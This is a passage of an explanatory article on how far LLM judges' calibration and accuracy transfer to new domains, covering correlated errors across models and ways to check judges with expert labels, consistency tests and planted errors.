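Temperature scaling probably carried over better because most of these judges were overconfident in every domain, so making their probabilities less extreme helped in almost all of them. The right shift for Platt scaling depends more on the domain, for example on how many of its answers are good. Even after the best correction, the judges' average score was about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50 percent. Most of the improvement may have come from making wrong verdicts less confident.

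Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model tested, started with a better score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted to another domain worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while the same method fitted to 16 labels from the new domain improved it by 0.052. This is only one judge, with 40 questions per domain, but it suggests that a correction from another domain can harm a good judge more than a weaker one.

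Afrin and Shihab also tested the shortcut of trusting a correction when the two domains have similar shares of correct answers. The difference in these shares correlated only weakly with how much Platt scaling changed the judges' scores (0.25, 95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55). When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09.

No method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain without either labels from that domain or an assumption about how it resembles the old one. Suppose a judge gives every answer in the new domain the same score. Without labels, the developer would see the same data whether 25 percent or 75 percent of those answers were correct. The developer would therefore have to choose the same probability in both cases, and it would be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

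Other tests have been more successful. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Jury-on-Demand, which uses features of a text, such as its length and topic, to predict which of ten AI judges will agree with human experts on it. It then averages the scores of the most promising judges. To test the system on unfamiliar material, the researchers trained it without one source of data and then applied it to that source. The table shows agreement with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

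| Task | Source left out of training | Jury-on-Demand | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of answers | ALCE | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of answers | HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Relevance of answers | MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Faithfulness of summaries | DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness of summaries | SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness of summaries | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 |
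| Faithfulness of summaries | UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The jury beat the best single judge on six of the seven sources, even though the researchers could identify the best judge only afterwards. But its advantage was small, and its agreement with human raters varied widely between sources. Without ties, a tau of 0.92 means that the jury and the human raters put 96 percent of pairs in the same order, while 0.46 means 73 percent. A developer could reasonably expect the jury to do about as well as the best available judge on a new source, but couldn't predict how closely it would agree with human raters.

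The most encouraging result comes from counselling. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (October 2026), Hallmen and André studied 195 simulated conversations in which medical students discussed tick bites or vaccination, or trainee teachers spoke to parents. Four small AI judges scored the transcripts on qualities such as empathy and paraphrasing. A statistical model then combined those scores with features such as tone of voice and smiling to predict an expert's overall rating.

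When the researchers trained this model on two of the collections and tested it on the third, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings. When they trained and tested it within a single collection, the correlation was 0.42. Part of the difference came from the larger training set, but the transferred model still reached 0.51 when it was trained on about as many conversations as the single-collection model.

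The predictions were better at ranking conversations than at matching the experts' ratings. On a five-point scale, conversations that experts rated 2 received an average prediction of 3.28, and those they rated 5 received 3.94. A teacher could use the system to choose which students to help first, but not to decide who passes.

In both successful studies, the material changed but the task stayed nearly the same, and neither study moved a judge between domains as different as mathematics and law. Jury-on-Demand moved from judging one set of summaries to judging another. The three counselling programmes, all at the same university, based their rating forms on different theories, but they all valued techniques such as active listening and offering support, and every form ended with an overall rating. When one of the judges scored the qualities on the experts' forms instead of general qualities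 such as clarity, the correlation in a new collection rose from 0.32 to 0.42.

### The number of domains is the sample size

A developer who has tested a judge on 10,000 questions in eight domains has a large sample of questions but only eight examples of how the judge performs in a domain. Suppose its accuracy across the eight averages 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A 95 percent prediction interval for its accuracy in one new domain is

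80 ± 2.36 × 8 × √(1 + 1/8)

or from about 60 to 100 percent. The 2.36 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the fact that eight domains give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Asking more questions in each domain would hardly narrow this interval if the differences between the domains are real. Testing more domains would narrow it only slightly. With 30 domains and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 63 to 97 percent. With only three, as in the counselling study, it would be almost useless, running from 40 percent to beyond 100.

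The calculation also assumes that the new domain is drawn at random from the same collection as the old ones. This is often false, because researchers tend to test judges in domains where answers are easy to check, while developers most want help in domains where checking is hard. An interval based on mathematics, programming and trivia could be far too optimistic for legal advice. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) found that agreement between models and people varied widely across 20 datasets, and recommends validating a judge on the specific task before using it.

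### How AI judges differ from human ones

AI judges are much easier to test than human experts. A developer can give a model thousands of questions from dozens of domains overnight, repeat the test with the answers in a different order, and run it all again a month later. Inferring that a judge is reliable in one field from its record in another has the same weaknesses whether the judge is a human or an AI, but with an AI, the developer can often test it directly in the new field instead.

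Validation results apply only to the judge as tested, including its prompt. When Li and colleagues removed the list of valid scores from a prompt, about 30 percent of the judges' scores changed by a point. This did little harm in their study, since one judge's agreement with the human raters stayed the same on 89 percent of the items. But a developer who rewrites the prompt for a new domain should test the judge again.

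The disadvantage of AI judges is that copies of a model make the same mistakes. If a thousand hospitals each ask their own epidemiologist about the scan, some will probably notice the lead-time bias even if many don't. If all the hospitals use the same model and it misses the bias, every hospital will get the wrong answer.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

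Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much such overlap reduces the information from a panel of judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The main panel of ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, so it provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so it provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. These three made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

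Validating the same three judges in one domain also revealed little about their accuracy in another. They averaged 92 percent accuracy on pairs of answers from RewardBench, but only 71 percent on a set of safety comparisons. Taking a majority vote didn't help on the safety set, where it was right 68 percent of the time. Five small open models scored almost the same on both sets, at 66 and 65 percent, so the leading models' advantage shrank from 26 points on RewardBench to 6 on the safety set.

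Human experts who trained together also share errors, but a hospital can look for an expert from another discipline. Most leading AI models learn from much the same text, and even judges that work in different ways may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds of model made correlated errors.

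### Checking a judge without an answer key

If a domain has no answer key, the best substitute is usually a small sample labelled by experts. Suppose a judge passes 60 percent of 5,000 legal answers, and lawyers grade a random 100 of them. If the judge passes 60 of those and the lawyers pass 40, the developer can subtract 20 points from the judge's overall pass rate without relying on error rates measured in mathematics.

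Combining a judge's verdicts with expert labels doesn't save much of the lawyers' time, though. Without a judge, a developer needs about 385 expert labels to estimate a share near 50 percent to within 5 points. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best method of combining its verdicts with expert labels can at most halve that number, to about 190. This limit applies when grading an answer is about as hard as producing it, no matter how many extra answers the judge grades.

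Very small samples can give impossible or imprecise results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's figures for film recommendations with only three labelled examples of films missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled cases for each of two systems, and the corrected difference between them could be anywhere from −15 to +20 points. The 16 labels in Afrin and Shihab's study were enough to make a judge less overconfident, but that is much easier than measuring its error rates.

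The sample also has to resemble the answers the judge will grade. If the lawyers label only easy cases, the judge will look better than it is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that errors may be more common on harder items, and shows that detecting rare problems reliably requires a very low rate of false alarms. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its flags will be false.

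A sample made up only of flagged cases would miss whatever the judge overlooked. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If such a judge flags no failures, no formula can recover the true number, so people have to check some of the cases it passed.

Experts should label the answers before they see the judge's verdicts. According to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, people who see a system's assessment first usually go along with it, even when it is wrong. The judge would then appear to agree with the experts because the experts had copied it.

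Experts can also help by writing correct reference answers for the judge to use. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when it graded single answers with human references, compared with 0.52 for the much stronger GPT-4o with its own references. The references have to be right, though, and 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written MT-Bench references that Krumdick and colleagues checked were wrong or inconsistent. References are also less useful for questions with many good answers, and if experts disagree about what a good answer is, neither references nor labels can resolve the disagreement.

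The hospital could test a judge on questions that will be answered later, by asking it to predict the results of unfinished screening trials and calculating its Brier score when the results come in. This requires no expert opinion, but trials can take years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Predicting a result is also a different skill from grading advice, and the questions that resolve soon may be unlike the ones that matter most, as with forecasts of human extinction.

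Consistency checks, such as swapping the order of two answers, take less work and can start at once. Disagreement between judges also shows how large their error rates must be. If two judges disagree on 30 percent of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one must have an error rate of 15 percent or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning by working out every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts.

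Such checks can show that a judge is unreliable but not that it is reliable, because judges that always agree may share every mistake.

A developer can learn more by planting errors, which applies Chen and colleagues' second condition. An epidemiologist could take a sound answer about the scan, alter it so that the two survival figures are measured from different dates, and see whether the judge's score falls. This works even if nobody knows the best possible answer, because the epidemiologist knows the change made the answer worse. But the epidemiologist can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.
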